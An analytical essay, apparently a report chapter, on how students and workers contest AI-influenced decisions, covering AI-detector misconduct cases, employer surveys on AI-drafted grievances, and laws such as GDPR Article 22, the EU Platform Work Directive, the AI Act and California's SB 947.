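Students have also won without going to court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston–Downtown successfully appealed an F. Suing can also make an accusation public, which an internal appeal avoids. According to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a student suing the University of Michigan is not allowed to do so anonymously. Future employers will be able to find the accusation even if the student wins.

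### What teachers can prove

Teachers who suspect AI use are often right but still can't prove it. Goldbach cites research that England's higher education regulator published in November 2026, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that many assessments are unsupervised and that students can use AI to complete many of them to a high standard with little effort. *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct* describes a British university where academic staff have to investigate suspected misconduct, gather the evidence and impose the penalty. If half of a lecturer's 200 essays looked suspicious, half-hour interviews with those students would take 50 hours.

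Banning detectors would leave teachers with their own judgement, which is less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one AI-written and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human or mixed.

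The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Applicants were less likely to get in for each AI-written essay they submitted, although the admissions office had no procedure for investigating AI use. An applicant who lost a place to a mistaken suspicion would never have learned of it. A student who is formally accused at least knows what to answer, and a suspicious teacher might drop the matter after seeing a good detector's result.

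Teachers do best with evidence that others can check. An invented reference is useful because anyone can look for the source, although the Groningen case shows that the university has to look properly. In another OIA case, a university relied heavily on fake references but did not explain why it rejected the student's drafts and list of correct sources, and it agreed to reconsider. An interview can also settle a dispute. One student in the OIA's case summaries admitted in an interview to using AI without declaring it, and lost the case.

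The University of Melbourne defends its use of Turnitin. *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says critics wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. A score that only prompts a teacher to look more closely can do much less harm than one that serves as proof, but a closer look is still stressful for the student. UMSU, the university's student union, describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The panel acknowledged how unreliable the detector was, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

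### Students who cite AI against their teachers

Students can also cite AI outputs against people who outrank them. The Daily Dot's *Student Accused Of Using AI Turns The Tables On Professor's Own Paper* (2026) recounts an anonymous post by a graduate student whose professor had accused them of using AI in a thesis chapter. The student ran one of the professor's papers through a detector, which flagged it too. If the professor wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed, this is a good reason to doubt the detector, because it shows that the detector can mistake this kind of academic prose for AI. It doesn't show that the student wrote the chapter. If the paper is recent, the detector may have been right about both the paper and the chapter.

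A business student in England lost a similar complaint. According to the OIA's summary, the student said that feedback on a dissertation was too generic and that a detector had found the feedback partly AI-generated. The university replied that such tools are not conclusive. The OIA agreed that the university could give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked, and noted that two people had marked the dissertation and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. Universities that punish students on a detector's score would find it hard to give the same reply, but the OIA treated detectors as weak evidence against both students and markers.

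Chatbot output helps students more in disputes about facts than in disputes about judgement. If a physics teacher marks an answer wrong, a student might use a chatbot to find that the answer key uses centimetres where the formula needs metres. The teacher can check this in a minute, so it doesn't matter that the student has less authority or that the chatbot tends to agree with its user. A chatbot's mark of 70 for an essay the teacher gave 62 is much weaker evidence. The student chose the prompt and may have left out the marking criteria, and the university has given the teacher the job of judging the essay. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) can't overrule a marker's academic judgement.

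That defence of the teacher's mark is weaker if an AI produced the mark. In 2025 The New York Times described a student at Southern New Hampshire University who received an A, then found that the professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT that included a grading rubric and a request for some nice feedback. Although the student had no reason to dispute the grade, the exchange was reason to ask who had assessed the work. The professor said she had read the essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed.

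An AI's marks may be reasonably accurate. Isley and colleagues built an AI scoring system for the admissions essays and weighted its criteria to fit the officers' own ratings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is close enough for comparing large groups of applicants, but it leaves room for large differences on a single essay. A teacher who has read the essay can explain such a difference to the student or correct it, but one who has only passed on the AI's mark has to explain a decision they did not make, as the loan officers did, even though the teacher had the authority to make it.

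## Workers who use AI to argue against their employers

An employee who cites AI against an employer has no power to give orders. If a chief executive justifies an instruction with "ChatGPT says to" and an accountant replies with the opposite answer from ChatGPT, the executive can ignore it. Employees therefore tend to use AI to write grievances (formal complaints under the employer's own procedure) or employment tribunal claims.

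AI can give workers the expertise to find out their rights and state their case, but this does not by itself give them authority, which depends on whether the person who decides gives their statement any weight. Suppose a café worker in Britain works five days a week under a contract that allows 20 days' paid holiday a year, including public holidays. A chatbot can tell the worker that the legal minimum is 28 days and draft a letter to the employer. The letter carries weight because the employer can check the law and the contract, and it would carry just as much if the worker had written it alone.

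If the worker complains instead that a manager humiliates staff, the chatbot can put the events in order and name the policy they may breach. But it did not see what happened, and the employer will decide mainly on what witnesses say. Many grievances are like this. When Brightmine, which publishes information for HR departments, surveyed UK HR professionals, they most often named relationships with managers (67%), bullying or harassment (52%) and relationships with colleagues (49%), according to The Global Recruiter's *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge*.

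### What the surveys counted

Most of the figures on AI-written grievances come from firms that sell advice, information or insurance to employers. *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* (2025), from the law firm Irwin Mitchell, reports the earliest of the dated surveys below. *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances*, from WorkNest, which advises employers, has the largest sample. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed employers across Europe, and LawFuel's sponsored post *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026) repeats its figures. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* (3 December 2026) reports the newest survey, by the insurance and consulting firm Gallagher.

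| First publisher | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin Mitchell, November 2025 | 200 HR professionals | 60% suspected AI in at least one grievance |
| WorkNest | Over 900 HR and business professionals | 70% saw a rise in AI-drafted grievances, and 37% saw a significant rise in suspected ones |
| Brightmine, summer 2026 | UK HR professionals who accepted an open invitation | 87% saw a rise in the past year |
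| Littler, August and September 2026 | Nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders | 74% saw employees use AI more for complaints, grievances or legal claims |
| Gallagher, December 2026 | 501 UK employers | Of those with more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a contributing factor |

These percentages count employers or HR staff, not grievances. An employer that went from one AI-written grievance to two counts as much as one that went from ten to 200, so a figure of 87% is compatible with AI writing most grievances or only a few. Respondents were also often guessing, since HR staff are unlikely to be much better at spotting AI text than the admissions officers in the previous section, who did only moderately better than chance. After a year of articles about AI grievances, they may suspect AI more readily.

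Brightmine (2026) wrote in its survey invitation that AI "is reshaping how workplace grievances are raised", which was roughly what the survey was meant to investigate. People who had received many such grievances had more reason to take part. One result also changed between publications. The Global Recruiter reports that 83% of those receiving AI-assisted grievances found them longer. Mason (2026) writes in Brightmine's own article, *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, that 83.1% said the longer grievances took more time to understand. These are different findings, because a long grievance can be easy to understand.

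The news reports also overstate Gallagher's finding. They open by calling AI a "significant cause" of the rise in disputes, but the finding was that AI was a "contributing factor". The 33% also covers only employers whose disputes had increased. If 40% of the 501 employers had seen an increase, for example, the third who named AI would be about 66 employers, or 13% of the sample.

Individual employees using chatbots can't explain most of the backlog in the UK's employment tribunals, which the reports cite as further evidence of the problem. Of the 537,000 claims open at the end of June, 467,000 (87%) were multiple claims, which groups of people bring jointly against the same employer.

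Despite these faults, the surveys are probably right that workers are using AI more in complaints. They all found an increase despite using different samples, and an increase is likely when so many employers encourage staff to use AI for other tasks. The surveys are much weaker evidence that AI has made complaints less justified. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its account of the trend, says the complaints themselves may not have changed.

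### More claims and fewer hearings in Ireland

Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) is a public body that decides disputes over employment rights. Mason Hayes & Curran's *WRC 2025 annual report round up* reports that it received 10,559 applications in 2025, containing 19,068 separate complaints. Applications rose 44% from 2024 and complaints rose 28%, while the number of hearings fell 14%, so there were about two thirds more applications per hearing.

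The WRC attributed its difficulties to the volume and complexity of cases. Éinde O'Donnell, an employment lawyer, added AI as a contributing factor at a webinar described in the Law Society of Ireland's *AI use ‘adding to capacity pressure on WRC’* (2026). An expert in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) also thought AI could be contributing to the rise in claims, because it makes the process more accessible.

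In the official figures, the number of complaints per application fell from about 2.0 to 1.8. It should have risen if AI mainly led people to add extra allegations to each application. The fall fits better with more people bringing a single, simple claim, perhaps including some who would once have stayed silent. But a change in the law or the economy could produce the same pattern, and the figures do not record who used AI.

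Wider access can also mean longer waits. O'Donnell said that parties were waiting six months on average for a first hearing date. The wait is usually harder on a dismissed worker who needs the money than on the employer.

### Complaints that failed

The best-known examples are of AI going wrong. Chambers' *The rise of AI-generated grievances* relays a Financial Times report of a grievance of about 1,000 pages, which came with a user guide for navigating it. Ailie Murray, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, wrote in Raconteur about a tribunal claimant who used AI to write a letter accusing the employer of corporate manslaughter, although nobody had died. Murray pointed out that employers must answer even arguments like this.

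Fernando Oliveira, a flight attendant without a lawyer, brought discrimination and harassment claims against Ryanair at the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC). The adjudication officer, Patricia Owens, rejected them in October 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *Complainant wasted WRC time with ‘phantom citations’*, Oliveira at first denied using AI, and Owens was not particularly concerned whether he had. She objected that his submissions were full of irrelevant, misquoted or non-existent citations. Mondaq's *Workplace Relations Commission annual report 2025 key takeaways* adds that she called his reliance on them "egregious and an abuse of process".

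A case citation is a strong appeal to authority because anyone can look up the ruling. An invented citation fails Walton's opinion question (what exactly did the source assert?) because there is no source. But Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that Owens rejected the claims because Oliveira had not provided "cogent evidence" for his allegations, so accurate citations would have spared him the rebuke but probably would not have changed the result.

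Imrich Ferko's case shows more clearly how AI can help a worker bring a complaint without giving them authority. Ferko, a former car wash worker, complained to the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) under the Irish law that entitles employees to written terms of employment. Irish Examiner's *Former car wash employee loses WRC case after admitting to using AI* reports that he admitted preparing the complaint with AI and could not clearly explain parts of it when he had to defend it at the hearing. The adjudicator said that getting help was not improper, but that Ferko remained responsible for the accuracy of the allegations.

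The Workplace Relations Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI tools to prepare material for submission* (2026) accepts that AI can help people organise their ideas and draft documents. It tells them to leave out anything they could not explain at the hearing, and warns that unchecked AI material may get little or no weight. Disclosing the use of AI is optional, though the Commission discloses that it used AI to draft parts of the guidance.

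Lost cases are a poor guide to how AI-assisted workers do in general. An employer may quickly settle a clear two-paragraph grievance about missing overtime pay without suspecting AI or calling a lawyer, and nobody writes about it. Lawyers do see the 1,000-page grievances, and some who write about them are also looking for clients. Clyde & Co's *Grievances written using AI* (2026), for instance, describes both the challenges for employers and how the firm can help. None of the survey figures above gives the share of AI-assisted grievances that employers upheld, which is needed to judge how these workers usually do.

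### When HR answers with AI

HR departments have started to use AI to read these complaints. Mason quotes an HR professional whose organisation uses AI to analyse complex grievances that often seem baseless, and who calls this "fighting fire with fire". Other departments use it to draft replies or an agenda for the meeting. In Littler's survey, 94% of employers were using AI somewhere in HR or employment law.

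Suppose a warehouse worker tells a chatbot, "My manager moved me to nights the week after I reported a broken guard rail." The chatbot turns this into eight pages with headings on discrimination, constructive dismissal and the duty of care. HR's chatbot summarizes the eight pages as "employee alleges several breaches of employment law and is unhappy with shift pattern", then drafts a courteous reply about how the company allocates shifts. The worker pastes the reply into the first chatbot and asks it to write an appeal. The correspondence no longer mentions the guard rail, which was the only part HR urgently needed to investigate.

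A good AI summary could pick out the mention of the guard rail on page six, which a tired reader might have missed. HR would do better to ask its AI for every factual allegation, with dates and page numbers, than for a general summary. But neither the worker's chatbot nor HR's can find out why the manager changed the shift, so someone has to ask the manager and look at the rota.

Lawyers often recommend an early meeting for the same reason. In Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), Owen John of the law firm Darwin Gray suggests using one to find out what concerns the employee and what outcome they want. This would break the loop quickly, since the warehouse worker would probably mention the guard rail early on.

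However, workers lose some of AI's help when they have to meet in person. In Brightmine's survey, 48.3% of HR professionals thought AI could help employees who are unsure how to raise a concern. Some of those employees are nervous, write better than they speak, or work in a second language, so they find it hard to talk to HR about their own manager. It helps to bring someone, such as a union representative, who can speak at the meeting and may know how the employer treated other people with the same complaint. The representative can also call on other members, which gives the employer a reason to listen. A chatbot can prepare the worker for the meeting but can't provide this support.

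### Does AI shift power to workers?

The argument that it does can be set out in four lines:

- Many workers with good complaints stay silent or state them badly, because they do not know their rights and cannot afford a lawyer.
- AI gives them the knowledge and the words at almost no cost.
- Employers give more ground to workers who know their rights and state their complaints well.
- Therefore, AI shifts power from employers to workers.

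The first premise is believable but leaves out workers' fear of retaliation. A worker may know exactly which rule the manager broke and still say nothing, because the manager sets the worker's shifts. The manager can still retaliate even if AI has explained the law against it to the worker.

The second premise holds for general rules like the holiday minimum, but less well for advice on a particular dispute, where the chatbot gets only one side's account and tends to agree with it. Suppose a dismissed worker has a 30% chance of winning £20,000, and the employer offers £8,000 to settle. The claim is worth £6,000 on average, so the worker should accept. If a chatbot puts the chance at 70%, the claim appears to be worth £14,000, and the worker turns down a good offer. A worker who pastes confidential company documents into a public chatbot may also give the employer a reason to discipline them,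 and the chat log may later become evidence.

But having no advice can cost a worker just as much. If the true chance of winning were 60%, the same claim would be worth £12,000, and a worker who knew nothing about the law might gladly take £3,000. AI will help some workers reject bad offers and mislead others into rejecting good ones. Which group is larger depends on how good the advice is, so workers should benefit more as models improve.

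The third premise faces the most serious objections. The rota, the manager's emails and the pay records of colleagues in the same job are on the employer's systems, and a dismissed employee may lose access to them the same day. Gordon (2026), who advises employers, describes the new claims in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* as long and "legalised" but often light on factual detail. The chatbot may be the cause, or the worker may not have the details. AI can draft a request for the records, but the worker's rights to data determine whether the employer must hand them over. Even an AI that made no mistakes about the law could only use the information the worker was able to supply.

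Employers may also discount a polished complaint because they think AI wrote it. Sheila Attwood of Brightmine told The Global Recruiter that employees present complaints more formally "often in the belief that this adds authority and credibility". Formality may once have added credibility, because a careful, well-organised grievance took days to write and people with weak complaints seldom bothered.

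Suppose 100 workers have strong complaints and 100 have weak ones. Before AI, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second write polished grievances, so a polished grievance has an 80% chance of being strong. With AI, 90 of the first group and 80 of the second do, and the chance falls to 53%. In this example, AI helps 50 more workers with strong complaints state them well, but HR can now infer almost nothing about a complaint's strength from its polish and would be right to stop giving polish any weight.

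HR would be wrong to treat polish as a sign that a complaint is weak, because in the example a polished grievance is still slightly more likely to be strong than weak. John advises HR to start by running the grievance through an AI detector and mentions that several are free. Free detectors can be very unreliable, as the previous section showed, and HR could not use even a perfect one to determine whether the complaint is true. John also says that the use of AI does not change the employer's duty to deal with a grievance fairly, so the purpose of running the detector is unclear.

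Workers can also gain from a complaint that convinces nobody, because answering it costs money. Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes* reports that 20% of the employers in Gallagher's survey had approved a flexible working request they might otherwise have rejected, because of the possible legal costs, and 19% had delayed a dismissal. These employers were worried about disputes in general, not only AI-written ones. But if the prospect of a dispute makes employers give way, a tool that makes disputes easy to start gives workers some leverage. That leverage should grow in Britain from 1 January 2027, when employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years.

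This kind of power helps a worker with a baseless complaint about as much as one with a good complaint, and employers can find ways around it. Of the employers Gallagher surveyed, 48% said the new employment laws made them more likely to use contractors or freelancers, who generally can't claim unfair dismissal. Employers can also stop reading. Murray describes claimants who send several emails a day, often raising new issues, until sometimes the only option is not to reply. An employer who has stopped reading by the tenth email will miss any serious allegation in it.

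AI therefore most helps workers like the café worker with the contract, who already have proof and only need to know the rule or how to word their argument. That worker needs a short letter to send with the contract, and a chatbot will write one if asked.

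## Contestability and the legal rights behind it

The café worker who was short of holiday could read both the contract and the law. A worker whom an AI system has rated a poor performer may not even know that the system exists. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of, question and reverse a decision based on an AI output. It has five conditions:

- **Notice:** the person learns that an AI output contributed to the decision.
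- **Access:** the person can see the data about them and the reasons for the decision.
- **A forum:** somebody has to consider the person's objection.
- **Power to reverse:** whoever considers the objection can change the decision.
- **No penalty:** objecting does not cost the person shifts, pay or the job.

Suppose an employer suspends a driver because software counted 14 late deliveries in a month. The driver needs to know that software did the counting, and which deliveries it counted, to show that a closed bridge delayed nine of them. A manager then has to listen and be able to lift the suspension. The driver will probably keep quiet if the last person to complain lost their weekend shifts.

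A wrong decision stands if any one of the five conditions is not met. For example, better explanations won't get suspended drivers back to work if nobody has the power to reverse a suspension. Even if each condition is met for 80% of the wrongly suspended drivers who reach it, all five are met for only about a third (0.8⁵).

An employer can provide transparency, explanation or human oversight without providing contestability, although people often treat them as equivalent. The driver's employer could be transparent by publishing its whole scoring formula and still accept no appeals. It could explain the suspension clearly in an email from an address that takes no replies. It could also provide real oversight by having a supervisor check every suspension and cancel some of them, but a supervisor who sees only the software's delivery times and never hears from the driver won't find out about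 the bridge.

The driver could also win without a full explanation. A notice of the bridge closure would be enough, even if nobody could say how the software weighed lateness against other factors. The driver needs only enough information to know what to respond to, which is usually much less than it takes to understand the model.

### Houston's secret scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district aimed to part with 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers knew their scores and could have a hearing before losing their jobs, but they had no way to check the scores. SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district, which conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they had.

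In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, allowed a trial on the teachers' main claim, that the secrecy violated their constitutional right to due process, which here meant a fair chance to defend their jobs. Smith noted that a low score could result from a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and that a teacher could not discover either. Correcting an error was also difficult, because the district would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores. The teachers therefore had notice and a forum where they could offer evidence of good teaching, but without access to the data and code they could not undercut the score itself, and the forum had little power to correct it.

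Smith did not find that the scores were inaccurate, and he rejected a separate claim that using them was irrational. He also thought SAS could keep its formula secret, since the district could stop using a secret formula to make such decisions. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling is of limited use to other workers. The constitutional right binds only public employers and protects only staff with a legal claim to keep their jobs, so an accountant at a private company would need to rely on some other law.

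### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, also binds private companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases.

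The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established what knowledge or qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court did not need to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. But it asked the right questions about the review, since an employee who can't assess the software's evidence and hears nothing from the driver has little reason to disagree with the software.

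On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain scores it kept on its drivers, including one for the probability of fraud. The court mostly rejected both companies' claims of trade secrecy. Uber still didn't give two drivers the required explanations, so in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000.

### When a score counts as the decision

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. Under the exceptions listed in TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a wholly automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand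 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The CJEU took that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because the bank made the decision.

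The court disagreed, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Because the bank drew so strongly on the score, calculating it was itself an automated decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that this held even if people at the bank were involved. Had the court ruled the other way, OQ would have had rights only against the bank, which didn't know the agency's formula. The American loan officers who could only apologise for their software's refusals were in much the same position as OQ's bank. In Europe, a score they could hardly ever depart from would probably count as the decision.

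In February 2025 the court ruled on what people in OQ's position can find out. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

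This kind of explanation would help the suspended driver. If the employer says ten late deliveries would not have led to a suspension, the driver knows that the bridge matters, because without those nine deliveries the count falls to five. But the explanation wouldn't show whether ten is a fair limit. Under the Austrian ruling, a company like SAS couldn't end the argument by saying its formula was secret.

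### Rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to meeting all five conditions. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, about 43 million in the EU according to the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) summarises their rights as information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions.

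Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask a contact person to explain any decision that an automated system made or supported, and gets written reasons for the most serious ones. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have given clinicians similar protection.

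But the directive depends on national laws, which most EU countries have not passed. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries, omitting Lithuania, and found that about half of the rest were debating legislation. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions also fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

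A country that implements an EU directive late risks a fine, but delivery riders don't receive that money. A directive binds governments, so a rider there generally can't enforce it against a private platform until a national law implements it. Until then, the rider has to rely mainly on the GDPR and argue, as the Uber drivers did, about whether a person was really involved.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

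The EU's AI Act covers ordinary workplaces and schools as well as platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. In employment, these include systems intended for choosing applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, or evaluating performance. In education, they include systems for admissions, marking and detecting cheating in tests. It isn't clear whether that last category includes a detector that a university runs on take-home essays.

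Before using a high-risk system, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives. They will also have to tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them, and assign competent people with real authority to oversee it. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a human made based on the AI's output, so it reaches further than Article 22.

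These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. That law came into force six days before the original start date, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are among those postponed. Workers can therefore probably do little with it before the end of 2027. Since February 2025, however, the Act has generally barred employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions.

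Even when the Act applies in full, it will give a dismissed employee an explanation but no appeal to someone who can reverse the dismissal. The employee could complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act or use the explanation in an ordinary employment claim.

### California's SB 947

On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1979 for clinicians and SB 947 for employees in general. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but may rely on one "primarily" if a human corroborates the decision. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) overstates this restriction when it says the new laws ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

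Suppose software flags an employee for 12 late logins. The human reviewer can check the flag against the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the flag, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer is not allowed to use it. The employer could still dismiss the employee for another reason.

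Corroboration can be a weak check, because the law lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. If a network fault delayed the employee's logins, the login records will match the flag. Testimony from a colleague who saw the employee at a desk at nine o'clock would be much better evidence. A June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), required an "independent investigation" instead. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, files and interviews. That is good advice, but the law lists these only as sources a reviewer may use.

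An employer that relied primarily on the software must say so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. In that notice, the employer must state that a human corroborated the output, name someone the employee can contact, and state that it may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data. The June version would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of that data, the output, the name of the software's maker and any assessment of its effects. Under the final law, an employee may get a description of the login data without ever seeing the score.

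SB 947 also provides no appeal. The human reviewer checks the decision before the employee hears about it, and doesn't have to ask for the employee's side. Employees can't sue under the law, as the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirms. They have to rely on the state's Labor Commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor to enforce it. The penalty is $500 per violation, so 20 uncorroborated dismissals might cost an employer $10,000, although these officials can also ask a court for damages.

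A more helpful clause applies once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. This puts the burden of justification on the employer that followed the system, whereas in the recruiting team described earlier, only the person who departed from the software's ranking had to explain themselves.

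The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It doesn't cover employees whose union contract expressly waives it and also protects them from algorithmic management.

### The objections of business groups

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In June, the Chamber and other business groups told the Assembly committee that the bill covered even low-risk uses, would expose small employers to expensive lawsuits, and would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The fear of lawsuits was probably exaggerated, because by then lawmakers had removed employees' right to sue and left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The strength of the argument about bias depends on the tool. A consistent attendance record might well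 protect an employee from a prejudiced manager, but a manager can corroborate such a record in minutes.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected more precisely that the bill doesn't define when reliance becomes primary. It also thought the bill unnecessary because California's privacy agency already has rules on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027. Those rules apply when a business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

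This is a clearer test than "primarily", and close to the one the Amsterdam court applied to Uber. Under the privacy rules, a business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or offer them an appeal to a human who considers what they submit and can reverse the result. That remedy is better than anything in SB 947, but it applies only where no human was properly involved. An employee gets no appeal if their manager read the output, looked briefly but competently at the file and followed the software. AB 1018, a broader California bill, would have offered an appeal in such cases too, but on 1 September GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still listed it as having passed only one chamber.

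The table compares what the four main laws give a worker once they apply in full.

| | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the decision | The sole basis | Made or supported it | A high-risk system's output was a basis | The primary basis |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the decision |
| Access | Explanation of how the system used the data | Explanation, and written reasons for serious decisions | Explanation of the AI's role | Description of the employee's own data |
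| Forum | A human at the company | Human review, with a reply in two weeks | Complaint to a regulator | A contact person, or a complaint to the state |
| Power to reverse | A right to contest, with no set outcome | Correction or compensation if the decision infringed rights | None for the worker | Only in the check before the decision |
| No penalty | No specific rule | Protected | Protected when reporting breaches | Protected |

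### "Solely", "primarily" and the manager with a chatbot

Suppose the chief executive who likes to quote ChatGPT asks it whether to dismiss the accountant, and dismisses him after it says yes. The executive will say that Article 22 doesn't apply because a human made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling offers the accountant some help, but it depended on a bank that followed low scores in almost all cases, and one conversation doesn't show that the executive routinely follows ChatGPT. Even if the executive had asked about 20 employees and followed the advice 19 times, its answers may just have reflected what the executive already thought. The Amsterdam test doesn't help much either, because the executive knows the accountant, has full authority to decide, and could easily hold a short meeting first.

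SB 947 might cover the conversation. It defines an automated decision system as one that issues "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. "Dismiss the accountant" is a recommendation, but a page of arguments on both sides is harder to classify. The executive could then say that ChatGPT was only one consideration among several. That would be true if the executive had already made up their mind, because someone who uses an AI output as a pretext isn't relying on it.

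The accountant may also never hear about the conversation. An employer has to give notice only if it relied primarily on the system, and the employer decides whether it did. An employee who gets no notice can't tell whether the manager used no AI, used it a little or ignored the law. The clause that shifts the burden of proof helps only people who can already show that the employer used AI.

An email saying "ChatGPT says we should let you go" would show that the company had consulted ChatGPT about the dismissal. The executive would then have to say whether its advice was the main reason. If it was, the company must prove that somebody corroborated the advice. If it wasn't, the company must show what else the decision was based on. In either case, quoting ChatGPT would not be enough to justify the dismissal. However, managers can avoid this scrutiny by following a chatbot's advice without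 quoting it to their staff.

The AI Act has a similar gap. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in employment or education counts as high-risk. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose product. A company that repurposes such a product for a high-risk use can take on a developer's duties, but it is uncertain whether one manager's question would count as repurposing.

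Lawmakers could use broader words, as the Platform Work Directive does by covering decisions that software "supported". But that wording might also cover a manager who asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a dismissal letter. When Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, he similarly complained that it imposed notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

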